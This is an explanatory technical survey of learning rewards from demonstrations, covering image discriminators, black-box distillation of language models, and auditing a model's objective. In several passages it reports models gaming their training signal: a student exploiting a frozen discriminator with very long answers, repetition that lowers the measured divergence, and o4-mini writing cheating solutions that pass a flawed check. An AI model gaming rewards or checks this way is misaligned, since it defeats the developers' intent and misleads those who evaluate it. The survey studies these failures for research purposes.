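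In practice, λ values between 5 and 10 worked best, and the researchers used 10 in most later tests. At 20, the pictures covered less of the variety in the photographs, and at 40 the model collapsed. Reinforcement learning ran for only 3,000 steps, so a moderate overshoot in the target may have partly compensated for stopping early. For SiT, one of four models tested, the best setting reduced the FID without guidance from 9.38 to 2.62. All four generators also scored higher on four preference models after training, although the researchers hadn't trained on those scores. They didn't have people evaluate the pictures.

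The choice of features mattered more than the discriminator's accuracy. Beltran-Velez and colleagues froze a pretrained vision network and trained a linear classifier on its output. When they trained a whole discriminator from scratch, it classified 95% of validation pictures correctly but gave the worst results, presumably because it used differences that have little to do with how good a picture looks. The table shows results for a generator called REPA with different feature networks at λ = 1. The distances use the FID formula with features from each of three networks, so they are comparable only within a row.

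| Features used to measure distance | Before training | DINOv2 discriminator | SigLIP discriminator | InceptionV3 discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 (FID) | 6.43 | 2.14 | 2.34 | 5.68 |
| DINOv2 | 159 | 58.3 | 87.1 | 151 |
| SigLIP | 31.2 | 14.3 | 16.1 | 29.9 |

A discriminator with InceptionV3 features hardly improved even the distance computed from those features. The researchers suspect that a network trained only to classify objects doesn't represent visual structure in a form that a linear classifier can use.

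Beltran-Velez and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could have achieved the same result. They used flow matching to train the original REPA model on pictures generated by a REPA model that had been through this reinforcement learning. After more than 900,000 steps and 50 million pictures, over 150 times as many as reinforcement learning had used, the newly trained model still fell well short of the one that had generated the pictures. This is consistent with the proof that IRL can reduce to SFT, because the proof assumes that SFT maximises likelihood and reaches the exact optimum. Flow matching instead minimises errors in the predicted direction, and stops before they reach zero. The researchers acknowledge that other losses computed on a model's own pictures might work as well as reinforcement learning.

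### Gradients through the discriminator

A policy gradient uses only the reward's value, but a discriminator of pictures can also supply the reward's derivative with respect to each pixel, as it does in an image GAN. For a picture with a single pixel of brightness b, suppose the reward is −(b − 0.6)² and the generator currently produces b = 0.4. The derivative is positive (0.4), so training should make the pixel brighter. A policy gradient requires sampling different brightnesses to find this direction. If the samples are 0.3 and 0.5, their rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, and the update raises the probability of 0.5. For a picture with a million pixels, the derivatives give a direction for each pixel, while a policy gradient uses only one score for the whole picture. Beltran-Velez and colleagues use such derivatives in their reinforcement-learning step instead of a policy gradient.

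Adversarial *distillation* does the same without framing the problem as reinforcement learning. Distillation trains a student model to produce in a few steps what its teacher produces in many. One popular method, distribution matching distillation (DMD), adjusts each of the student's pictures in the direction

$$\nabla_x \log p_{\text{real}}(x) - \nabla_x \log p_{\text{fake}}(x)$$

The teacher estimates the first term, and an extra diffusion model trained on the student's pictures estimates the second. The difference is the gradient of the log ratio between the two distributions, so a pair of diffusion models can supply the gradient of a maximum-entropy reward. DMD2, a later version, adds a discriminator and the loss −log D. The gradient passes from the discriminator through the picture to the student's weights.

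Unlike a policy gradient, this approach needs a differentiable reward, which excludes checks such as whether a program can read the words in a picture. It also has to trace gradients through the denoising steps, which takes a lot of computation when there are many, though this matters less for a student model with only two or four. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* mentions a hypothesis from earlier work that methods with direct access to the reward's gradient are more prone to exploiting errors in the reward.

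*AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by keeping DMD2's losses and also using its discriminator as a GRPO reward. Because the discriminator can score noisy images, every denoising step gets its own reward. The discriminator keeps learning throughout training. Distillation comes first because the discriminator's scores are unreliable while the student's images are still poor.

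The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5. DPG-Bench tests how well images follow detailed prompts, and GenEval tests whether the number, colours and positions of objects match the prompt.

| Method | Steps | DPG-Bench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 40 | 84.55 | 0.69 |
| DMD2 | 4 | 82.38 | 0.66 |
| AdvDMD | 4 | 84.65 | 0.70 |
| DMD2 | 2 | 82.01 | 0.65 |
| AdvDMD | 2 | 84.11 | 0.67 |

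With four steps, AdvDMD scored 84.65, slightly above its teacher, but the discriminator may not be the only reason. Wang and colleagues report the same score for a version that adds two existing reward models, HPS and ClipScore. With the discriminator as the only reward, the score was 84.06, above DMD2's but below the teacher's.

Training on a fixed reward alone was much less successful. Wang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train a four-step model on HPS, a model of human preferences. The trained model scored higher on HPS than the 40-step original (0.324 compared with 0.282), but a separate quality score fell from 4.14 to 3.91, and the pictures were badly blurred in places.

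### What the chosen images specify

The discriminator rewards images that resemble the reference pictures, so the choice of references determines what counts as good. A discriminator trained with ImageNet photographs as references also rewards their typical framing and lighting, while one trained with Qwen-Image's outputs could give a real photograph a low score. Mao and colleagues used this to change a generator's style. Training SD3 with anime pictures as references made it draw in an anime style, and science-fiction pictures moved it towards that genre. In a separate test, 200 reference pictures gave about the same similarity to the references as 1,000 did.

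A discriminator can learn from the references whether a picture matches its prompt only if it receives the prompt too. Suppose half the prompts ask for a cat and half for a dog, and the references are correct. A generator that draws dogs for the cat prompts and cats for the dog prompts produces the same overall mixture of pictures, so a discriminator that receives only the picture can't detect the error. Wang and colleagues' discriminator takes the prompt as an input, but the formula for Mao and colleagues' DINOv2 reward includes only the picture. Mao and colleagues' generator still improved on GenEval, from 0.61 to 0.69. This could be because SD3 usually draws roughly what the prompt asks for, and a picture with merged or missing objects may look less like a reference even to a discriminator that doesn't know the prompt.

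The frozen features set another limit. Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove that, with an ideal discriminator on features φ and λ = 1, training leads to the solution of

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to } \phi(x) \text{ having the same distribution for } \pi \text{ and the photographs}$$

The generator changes as little as possible while matching the photographs in everything the features measure. If the features don't measure whether a clock shows a possible time, the reward can't correct impossible clock faces, even if every clock in the photographs is right.

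Image discriminators can learn shortcuts, just as text discriminators did with length. Suppose a photographer picks 200 pictures for their composition, and 150 of them show sunsets. If the generator seldom draws sunsets, the discriminator can use them to recognize the photographer's picks, and training will make the generator draw more sunsets. Badly composed sunsets would help as negative examples, but the photographer would have to supply them because the generator draws so few.

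## Using model outputs as demonstrations

Many of the expert demonstrations in these experiments came from models. GPT-5 solved RARO's number puzzles, GPT-5.1 wrote PARED's answers for adults and children, and Qwen-Image drew the reference pictures for Stable Diffusion 3. Training a smaller *student* model on the outputs of a stronger *teacher* is called distillation. It is called *black-box* distillation when the teacher's owner sells access to its text but not its token probabilities. The teacher can answer any number of prompts cheaply, but its answers depend on how its developer trained it, which instructions it received and how the researchers sampled from it.

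### What a teacher's samples contain

Suppose a teacher gives the correct answer to a question with probability 0.6 and a common misconception with probability 0.4. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.69 and 0.31. Relative to a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the inferred difference in reward doubles from 0.41 to 0.81, although only the sampling temperature has changed. If the teacher slightly favoured the misconception, a low temperature would exaggerate that preference.

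Content filters around a model can also leave gaps in the data. When Sun and van der Schaar asked GPT-4 to complete 42,500 conversations from a safety dataset, the service's filter blocked so many that they got only 25,600 answers. The blocked conversations were probably among the most harmful, for which good example responses would be most useful.

A reward fitted to such samples rates resemblance to the teacher. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove this for discriminators that compare a teacher's answer with a student's answer to the same prompt. The best possible score is again a log ratio, here of the teacher's probability for an answer to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. Take a teacher that makes a particular mistake in 20% of its answers, and a discriminator that can detect only this mistake:

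| How often the student makes the mistake | Reward for making it | Reward for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.39 | −0.17 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.92 | 0.47 |

When a teacher model's demonstrations contain a mistake, the reward inferred from them helps a student that makes the mistake more often than the teacher, but teaches it to a student that seldom makes it. If both make it equally often, the reward does nothing to correct it. Treating expert errors as random doesn't solve this, because a teacher may give the same wrong answer to a question almost every time.

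### Inverse-RLignment and author detection

In Inverse-RLignment (2024), Sun and van der Schaar made an early attempt to learn a reward for language models from demonstrations written by a stronger model. They fine-tuned a small model (GPT-2 for harmlessness, Gemma 2B for helpfulness) on GPT-4's answers, trained a discriminator, and used the discriminator's log-odds to choose among the fine-tuned model's answers.

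Sun and van der Schaar used the fine-tuned model's answers as positive examples and those of the original small model, GPT-2, as negatives. Both sets come from versions of one model, so they differ mainly in what fine-tuning changed. If GPT-4's answers were the positives, the discriminator could separate the two sets by recognizing which model wrote each answer, because GPT-4 and GPT-2 differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and formatting. It would then have little basis for choosing between two answers from the same small model.

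The table gives their best-of-N results for harmlessness, scored by a separate, publicly available reward model. The last column shows how often the chosen answer scored higher than the answer the model gives without random sampling.

| Positive examples | Negative examples | Score, N = 2 | Score, N = 10 | Score, N = 50 | Wins, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original model | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 19.3% |
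| GPT-4 | Fine-tuned model | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 16.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | Original model | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 80.5% |
| Answers people preferred | Answers people rejected | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 73.5% |

When GPT-4's answers were the positives, choosing from more candidates made the result worse. A cue unrelated to harmlessness would have left the score roughly flat, so the discriminator must have used a cue that was more common in worse answers. The experiment doesn't identify that cue. Sun and van der Schaar expected the second row to be the worst, because fine-tuning removes some of the useful differences between the model's answers and GPT-4's, so authorship accounts for more of the differences that remain. The second row's scores are slightly lower than the first row's, but the gap is within the reported margins of error.

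When the fine-tuned model's answers serve as the demonstrations, the discriminator relies much less on detecting who wrote an answer, but it can no longer learn what GPT-4 did better than the fine-tuned model. The ideal discriminator's reward is now the log ratio of an answer's probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the original model. This reward measures how much fine-tuning raised the answer's probability, whether or not the change was an improvement. Sun and van der Schaar also calculated the ratio directly, without a discriminator, and it reached 2.38 at N = 50, close to the trained discriminator's 2.33.

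Best-of-N sampling can make such a fault much more common. Suppose the original model includes an invented fact in 10% of its answers, and fine-tuning on the teacher's text raises this to 30%. If nothing else distinguishes the answers, those with invented facts get a reward of log 3 ≈ 1.10 and the others get −0.25. If the system samples ten candidates from the fine-tuned model, there is a 97% chance that at least one contains an invented fact, and the system will then return an answer that contains one.

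GPT-4 also compared the selected answers with ordinary ones from the fine-tuned model. For harmlessness, it preferred the selected answer in 67.7% of cases and the ordinary one in 17.6%. For helpfulness, the figures were 93.2% and 2.9%. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may favor answers that resemble its own. Against answers selected by the reward model trained on human preferences, the new method won more often than it lost on harmlessness (42.2% to 22.7%) but lost more often on helpfulness (31.8% to 38.3%).

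Sun and van der Schaar emphasise that their method surpassed the demonstrator, whose answers scored 1.70 for harmlessness. That was a fairly easy target, because the fine-tuned model already scored 1.79 and GPT-4's filter had blocked some of the test prompts. SPIN, which contrasts the demonstrations with the model's own answers, scored between 1.75 and 1.77 over three rounds, so it didn't improve on fine-tuning. Sun and van der Schaar lacked the resources to keep retraining the discriminator as the policy changed, and left that to later work.

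### GAD

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) did retrain the discriminator in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), uses the teacher's text as positive examples throughout. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that scores each answer. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, with the teacher's answer always counted as preferred.

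In the first epoch, the student learns from the teacher's answers by SFT, and the discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. In the next two epochs, the student generates eight answers per prompt and is trained with GRPO on the discriminator's scores, while the discriminator keeps learning from the new answers.

The initial epoch makes it harder for the discriminator to tell which model wrote a text. Without SFT for the student, the discriminator could do this easily, and the score of a 7-billion-parameter student fell from 50.8 to 49.7. Without initial training for the discriminator, the score fell to 49.0, slightly below SFT alone.

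Chi and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5-Chat to about 200,000 prompts from real conversations. GPT-4o rated each student's answer and a reference answer GPT-4o had written. A score of 50 means the two ratings were equal. The table gives results on 500 new prompts from the same source. Brackets show the average answer length in tokens.

| Student | Before training | SFT on the teacher's text | GAD |
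|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 (339) | 47.5 (318) | 48.9 (438) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 (345) | 49.2 (320) | 50.8 (414) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 (322) | 50.6 (319) | 52.1 (439) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 (334) | 47.6 (329) | 48.1 (372) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 (329) | 49.7 (320) | 50.3 (395) |

GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, with answers of 329 tokens. GAD beat SFT for every student. It also did better on three datasets from other sources, where SFT sometimes lowered the score. In comparisons by human annotators, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost every case.

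Length may explain part of the gain in GPT-4o's ratings. GAD's answers were 13% to 38% longer than SFT's, and the rating instructions listed "level of detail" among the qualities to judge. The largest student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's, so GAD hadn't simply made that student more like the teacher. Chi and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report partly by its GPT-4o score, which tends to favour versions that suit GPT-4o as a judge.

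Refitting the discriminator at least kept answer length under control. When the researchers trained the student against a frozen discriminator, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The same thing happened with PARED's frozen discriminators.

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on two of the students, using GPT-5-Chat answers released with GAD and three judges from outside OpenAI. Averaged over four test sets, each judge scored GAD slightly higher than SFT, by 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.1, 2.4 and 1.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Drawing half of the discriminator's comparisons from a store of recent ones added another 1 to 2 points.

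### Resembling the teacher and solving the problem

Mathematics gives a clearer test than chat because an answer is right or wrong whatever its style. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. It compared GAD with two rewards based on the teacher's assessment of the student's work. In one, the teacher gives each solution an overall score. In the other, the teacher compares four of its own solutions with the student's attempts, writes a list of weighted criteria, and marks each attempt against the list. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in four competitions.

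| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.2 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| GAD | 27.5 | 23.3 | 12.8 | 14.1 |
| Teacher's overall score | 62.5 | 56.6 | 28.9 | 38.8 |
| Teacher's criteria | 65.0 | 58.8 | 31.7 | 41.7 |

The same teacher was far more useful for grading outputs than for providing text to imitate. Hong and colleagues trained for one epoch rather than the three used in the original GAD experiments, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap, but GAD was far behind. Grading also requires paying for many more calls to the teacher during training.

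*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for GAD's difficulty, which resembles the trouble PARED's discriminators had choosing among candidates. A discriminator can tell the teacher's answers from the student's without usefully ranking the student's own answers. GRPO then enlarges the small differences between the scores of the student's answers, including any noise. Refitting the discriminator doesn't remove this problem while the student's answers remain easy to tell from the teacher's.

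Even the teacher's exact probabilities can be a poor guide to correctness. Hong and colleagues ranked a fixed set of solutions to AIME 2024 problems in two ways. Ranking by the criteria placed a correct solution above an incorrect one 90% of the time, but ranking by the probability the teacher assigned to the text did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. They suggest that fluent but flawed reasoning can be more probable under the teacher than correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style. The result is only indirect evidence about GAD's reward, which also depends on the student's probability, but it shows that favoring text that resembles the teacher's can mean favoring incorrect solutions.

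### When a model's answer can replace an expert's

A model's answer is a good substitute for a person's when a check covers everything that matters. Cai and colleagues discarded the Countdown puzzles that GPT-5 failed, so every remaining demonstration was correct. But a filter removes only the faults it tests for. For VARL's experiment, o4-mini wrote cheating solutions that passed the flawed check.

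Filtering also changes the mix of problems the student is trained on. If half the problems are easy and the teacher solves 95% of those but only 20% of the hard ones, hard problems make up 17% of the filtered data. A student can closely match the teacher on that dataset and still have learned little about hard problems.

Model outputs can be better training data than human text when the goal is to reproduce the teacher model. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested this with language models that generate text by gradually removing noise. Students that learned to match the teacher's predictions did better when trained on the teacher's text than on real web text. The paper's explanation is that a student should follow the teacher's way of generating text, which real documents don't reflect. This result supports using model text to transfer a model's abilities,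 but it doesn't show that the teacher's answers are as good as a human expert's.

Criteria based on a single solution from a capable model can also penalise other valid methods. When Hong and colleagues had the teacher write the criteria from only one of its own solutions, the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 65.0% to 47.1%. Accuracy also fell by 3.3 points when they told the teacher which model had written each solution it was marking, so knowing the author can distort direct marking as well.

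The training objective can narrow variety further. Chi and colleagues tested GAD with a toy teacher that had several separate groups of likely outputs and a student that could represent only one. SFT spread the student's probability across all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on outputs the student could represent. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) found a similar effect when minimising KL(student‖teacher), the divergence that a refitted log-odds reward reduces. The student gave the teacher's most common kind of output a higher probability than the teacher did. This can keep a small model from blending two good answers into a poor one, but it can also leave the student using only the teacher's most common approach.

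The method a teacher model uses most often may work poorly for the student. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a constructed example with two ways to solve a problem. The teacher uses the first method for 80% of its attempts and can succeed with either, solving 94% of problems overall. The student uses the first method for 20% of its attempts and succeeds with it only 10% of the time. It uses the second for the other 80% and succeeds with it 80% of the time, so it solves 66% of problems overall. If the student copies the teacher's choice of method without getting better at either one, its success rate drops to 24%.

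A student may also match its teacher more closely by producing text that is easier to predict. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) studied distillation in which the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own text. Some students began repeating themselves. After enough repetitions, both models predict further repetition, and sixteen repetitions reduced the measured divergence between them by a factor of 63 without improving reasoning. GAD's discriminator takes whole answers as input and could learn to reject repetition, since the teacher's answers seldom contain it.

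### Testing for inherited mistakes

The evidence is better on how students copy style than on whether they copy factual errors. Chi and colleagues found that the SFT student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD student did, but had a lower GPT-4o score. GAD therefore copies wording less literally, but a student can still repeat a false claim in different words. Hong and colleagues warn that a teacher's flawed criteria could pass its biases to the student, but their accuracy figures don't measure this.

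A direct test of whether the student inherits the teacher's errors would use questions with known answers that the teacher consistently gets wrong. Researchers could count how often the student gives the teacher's wrong answer before training, after SFT and after training on the learned reward. A rise in that answer, with no similar rise in other wrong answers, would be strong evidence of inheritance. The known answers matter because a judge model that makes the same mistake as the teacher would mark the inherited error as correct.

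## Inferring a model's objective from its outputs

Researchers can also apply IRL to a finished model by treating its outputs as demonstrations and looking for a reward that would explain them. An auditor might do this because the developer hasn't published the training reward, or because the reward is public but nobody knows how it affected the model. "Objective" has several meanings here, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

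### Four meanings of "objective"

Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer its customers. A reply earns a reward of 1 if the customer clicks a button marked "solved" and 0 otherwise.

| Objective | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | What the developer wants | Customers' problems get solved |
| Training reward | The score used in training | Clicks on "solved" |
| Explanatory reward | The reward that best explains the outputs | Whatever IRL infers from the replies |
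| Represented goal | An aim that the model encodes internally and uses to choose its outputs | Perhaps an estimate of whether the customer will click, perhaps nothing |

The training reward differs from the intended one if customers also click "solved" after a confident but false promise, such as "Your parcel will arrive tomorrow".

The explanatory reward can differ from the training reward when training never samples some kind of reply. Suppose offering an immediate refund would earn the most clicks, but the reference model does so in only one in a million replies. Training would probably never sample such a reply, so its probability would hardly change. IRL would then infer that refund offers earn no special reward, although their training reward is the highest.

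Every policy is the best one for some reward, so an explanatory reward exists even for a model that pursues nothing, and for one trained only by SFT, which uses no reward. The assistant might have learned only habits, such as apologising and sounding certain, or it might estimate how likely the customer is to click and choose its words accordingly. Both versions could write the same replies today and so have the same explanatory reward. But if the company then told them that customers had started to click only after short replies, the version that estimates clicks would write less, while the version with fixed habits would not change.

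### What each kind of access provides

In the most favourable case, the auditor knows the trained model's output probabilities π, the reference model's probabilities π_ref and the KL coefficient β, and training has reached its exact optimum. The training reward is then β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel. The reference model makes the confident promise in 10% of its replies and the trained model in 40%. Training has made the promise four times as likely and the other replies two thirds as likely, so their log ratios differ by log 4 − log(2/3) ≈ 1.79. Multiplying by β = 0.1 shows that the promise got a reward 0.18 higher than the other replies, so it received clicks 18 percentage points more often.

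If training stopped early, when the model made the promise in only 25% of its replies, the same calculation would give 11 points and understate the training reward.

An auditor who doesn't know β can still rank the replies to a prompt, but can't tell how much better one is than another. The difference would be about 2 percentage points with β = 0.01 and 90 with β = 0.5.

Losing the reference model does more damage, because the auditor then sees only that the assistant makes the promise in less than half of its replies, and might conclude that training discouraged it. The auditor can substitute a similar public model, but the inferred reward will then include every difference between that model and the actual reference. If the substitute makes the promise in 30% of its replies, the estimated advantage falls from 18 points to 4.

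Most commercial services return text without full output probabilities, so an auditor has to estimate them from samples. This works well for common replies. With 10,000 samples, an estimate of a 40% probability would usually be within one percentage point of the true value.

### Rare outputs

Samples are much less informative about replies that never appear. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 replies to a prompt and none reveals another customer's address. If each reply has probability p of revealing one, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.0003. An assistant that answers a million such prompts a day could still reveal about 300 addresses a day.

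If the reference model reveals an address with probability 0.001, the log ratio is below log 0.3 ≈ −1.2. It has no lower bound because p could be zero, so training may have discouraged the behaviour slightly or almost eliminated it. If the reference probability is 0.0001, the auditor can say only that the log ratio is below log 3 ≈ 1.1, and training might even have made the behaviour almost three times as common. Lowering the upper limit on p to one in a million would require about three million samples with no cases.

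Samples therefore constrain the reward least for rare, dangerous behaviour. An IRL method will still score such a reply, but the score comes from the method's features and assumptions. The calculation also covers only one prompt. If the model reveals addresses only when a customer uses a particular phrase, samples from prompts without that phrase provide no upper bound on how often it does so.

An auditor with access to a model's output probabilities can look up the probability of a particular dangerous reply without waiting for it to appear. However, someone has to think of the reply first, and calculating the probability that the model reveals an address in any wording requires summing over a huge number of replies.

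### Comparing two diffusion models

*Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023) studies a case close to the favourable one, where we have both a base model and an "expert" model that behaves better by some unknown standard. As in distribution matching distillation, the difference between the two diffusion models' *scores*, the gradients of their log-probabilities, is the gradient of the log ratio of their probabilities. Nuti and colleagues train a separate network whose gradient matches this difference at every noise level. They call the network's output the *relative reward*, which is unique up to a constant if both models are exact. Real denoisers make errors, so the difference between their outputs may not be the gradient of any function, in which case the network learns the closest approximation it can.

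A relative reward can differ greatly from the expert's preference. Suppose a base model and an expert both generate single-pixel pictures whose brightness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean brightness is 0.4 for the base model and 0.6 for the expert. The expert's score exceeds the base model's by 20 at every brightness, so the relative reward is 20 times the brightness plus a constant. It keeps rising beyond 0.6, although the expert rarely produces pictures much brighter than that. An auditor who treated the relative reward as the expert's preference would wrongly conclude that the expert's objective is to make pictures as bright as possible.

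Nuti and colleagues first tested the method in mazes with known goals. The base model moved between random points, and each of 32 experts always headed for one fixed goal. The recovered reward peaked within one grid cell of the true goal in 78% of cases. Agents trained from scratch on the recovered rewards scored 74% as high as agents trained on the true rewards. These are good results for a method that never interacts with the maze, but an auditor relying on it would have placed 22% of the goals more than one cell away from their true positions.

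In three simulated running and hopping tasks, the researchers used the reward's gradient to steer a weak model at each denoising step. The model's average score rose from 27.8 to 32.4, mostly because of a large gain on one task. Steering with an ordinary discriminator of the same architecture left the average at 27.8. The reward also raised the score of a stronger model that wasn't used to train it, from 71.4 to 78.8, while the discriminator raised that model's score to 75.7.

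The last test compared Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that produces fewer violent or hateful pictures. The reward network separated the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy, and the pictures with the highest rewards looked harmless. But Safe Stable Diffusion has exactly the same weights as the original and differs only in its sampling procedure, which steers pictures away from a set of unwanted descriptions. There was therefore no training reward to recover, and no difference in what the two networks might represent. The recovered reward is useful only as a description of how the outputs differ. All the prompts also came from a collection designed to provoke unsafe pictures, so the experiment doesn't show what the reward would measure on ordinary prompts.

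### Recovering a toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reward used to train language models with RLHF. They trained two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) themselves, so they could compare the recovered reward with the real one, which was the negated score of a toxicity classifier.

The recovered reward is a weighted sum of the original model's internal features, in the style of Abbeel and Ng. Joselowitz and colleagues fitted it to pairs of texts, a harmless one o⁺ from the RLHF model and a toxic one o⁻ from the model before RLHF. The loss is −x when the harmless text gets the higher reward and −2x when the toxic text does, where x = R(o⁺) − R(o⁻). In the main experiments, they used larger penalties for a wrong order. The pairs already contrasted toxic text with harmless text, so the method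 didn't have to identify toxicity as the relevant difference.

Joselowitz and colleagues report that the recovered rewards classified human-labelled sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Their breakdown of errors on 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, is less favourable:

| Reward recovered from | Toxic sentences identified | Harmless sentences identified | Overall accuracy |
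|---|---|---|---|
| 70-million-parameter model | 50.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% |
| 410-million-parameter model | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% |

The second row fits the abstract's figure of "up to 85%". All these figures measure agreement with human labels, not with the training reward. For the larger model, the recovered reward and the training reward classified only 72.0% of the sentences the same way. On 14.6% of sentences the recovered reward was right and the training reward was wrong, which implies that the training reward was right about 83% of the time. Two classifiers with these accuracies would agree on a little over 70% of sentences even if their mistakes were unrelated. The recovered reward therefore seems to reflect toxicity in general but little of the training reward's mistakes, which an auditor would most want to find.

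Small edits to the sentences also exposed differences between the training reward and the recovered rewards. Deleting an insult from one sentence raised the training reward from 1.28 to 4.13 but barely changed the reward recovered from the smaller model, which went from 1.37 to 1.39. Rewording a harmless notice about deleting a web page left the training reward almost unchanged but lowered the reward recovered from the larger model from 18.28 to 7.75. The training and recovered rewards have different scales, so only the pattern of change is comparable.

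### Retraining on the recovered reward

Joselowitz and colleagues then used the recovered rewards to train new models. The table shows the percentage of continuations that were toxic on a standard set of prompts, averaged over 15 runs for the trained models. In the last row, the reward came from a model whose RLHF had hardly reduced its toxicity.

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
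|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| RLHF with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| RLHF with the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| RLHF with a reward recovered after poor RLHF | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The recovered rewards worked about as well as the originals. This is a weak test for the larger model, because the original reward had reduced toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points. The reduction was large for the smaller model, but the recovered reward had missed half of the toxic test sentences. Evidently, a reward can have the same effect in training as the original without accurately copying it.

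The last row shows that a reward that explains a model's outputs can differ greatly from the reward used to train it. The reward recovered from the poorly trained 70-million-parameter model classified every test sentence as harmless, and training a new model on it produced more toxic outputs than SFT alone. IRL could recover only what training had changed in the outputs, which in this case was very little.

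The researchers also saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the rewards for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well, but some gave large penalties to toxic text while others gave large bonuses to harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because a practitioner can choose the reward that suits the task. That is reasonable for training a new model, but it doesn't help an auditor, because the original model was trained with only one reward and the auditor would have to choose among the eight.

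### Uncertainty about the recovered reward

An auditor can use Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this distribution makes it possible to train policies that account for the remaining uncertainty and to collect more data where it would help most.

An auditor learns most from prompts on which the candidate rewards disagree. Suppose the auditor considers two rewards equally likely, one for polite text and one for short text. If the trained model's answer is both more polite and shorter than the original model's in every pair, the two rewards predict the data equally well, and their probabilities stay at 50% however many pairs the auditor collects. Now suppose the trained model's answer in one pair is more polite but longer. If each reward favours its own kind of answer by one point,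 the Bradley–Terry formula gives this result a probability of 73% under the politeness reward and 27% under the brevity reward. The odds for politeness become 2.7 to 1, and after three such pairs they are 20 to 1.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied this approach to models trained to avoid toxic text. They again modelled the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, and the known training reward was a toxicity classifier. They started from a normal distribution over the weights, split the data into five rounds, and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next. The table compares one round with five for a one-billion-parameter model. A lower log-determinant means a narrower distribution over the weights.

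| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| AUC for identifying toxic text | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |

Bou and colleagues conclude that the sequential procedure makes the reward far better determined, even though the reward's accuracy hardly changes. The drop in the log-determinant looks large because it sums the changes in all the weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's hidden state, the standard deviation of each weight fell by only about 16% on average. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts, so the reduction in uncertainty must come from additional data or from the approximation that makes the calculation manageable, not from updating in stages.

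The difference between rounds was clearer after retraining. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the average reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by writing disconnected fragments. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier. An auditor who looked only at the accuracy on pairs would have had little warning of the first-round failure.

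The variance of the recovered reward also helped to detect unusual inputs. The researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the resulting outputs. The classifier's toxicity score did little better than chance, with an AUC below 0.6, while the variance reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and an output's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation is mathematical, since the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of its features. The variance is therefore a good warning that a text is unfamiliar, but the correlation is not independent evidence that the variance shows when the reward is wrong.

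The method worked less well on helpfulness, where the recovered reward ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly for the one-billion-parameter model and 72.9% for an eight-billion-parameter model. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour. The distribution can be narrow even when the features are inadequate. If the company in the two-reward example had rewarded formal language, enough data could still make the auditor almost certain that it had rewarded politeness, because formality was not among the candidates.

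### Prediction as evidence

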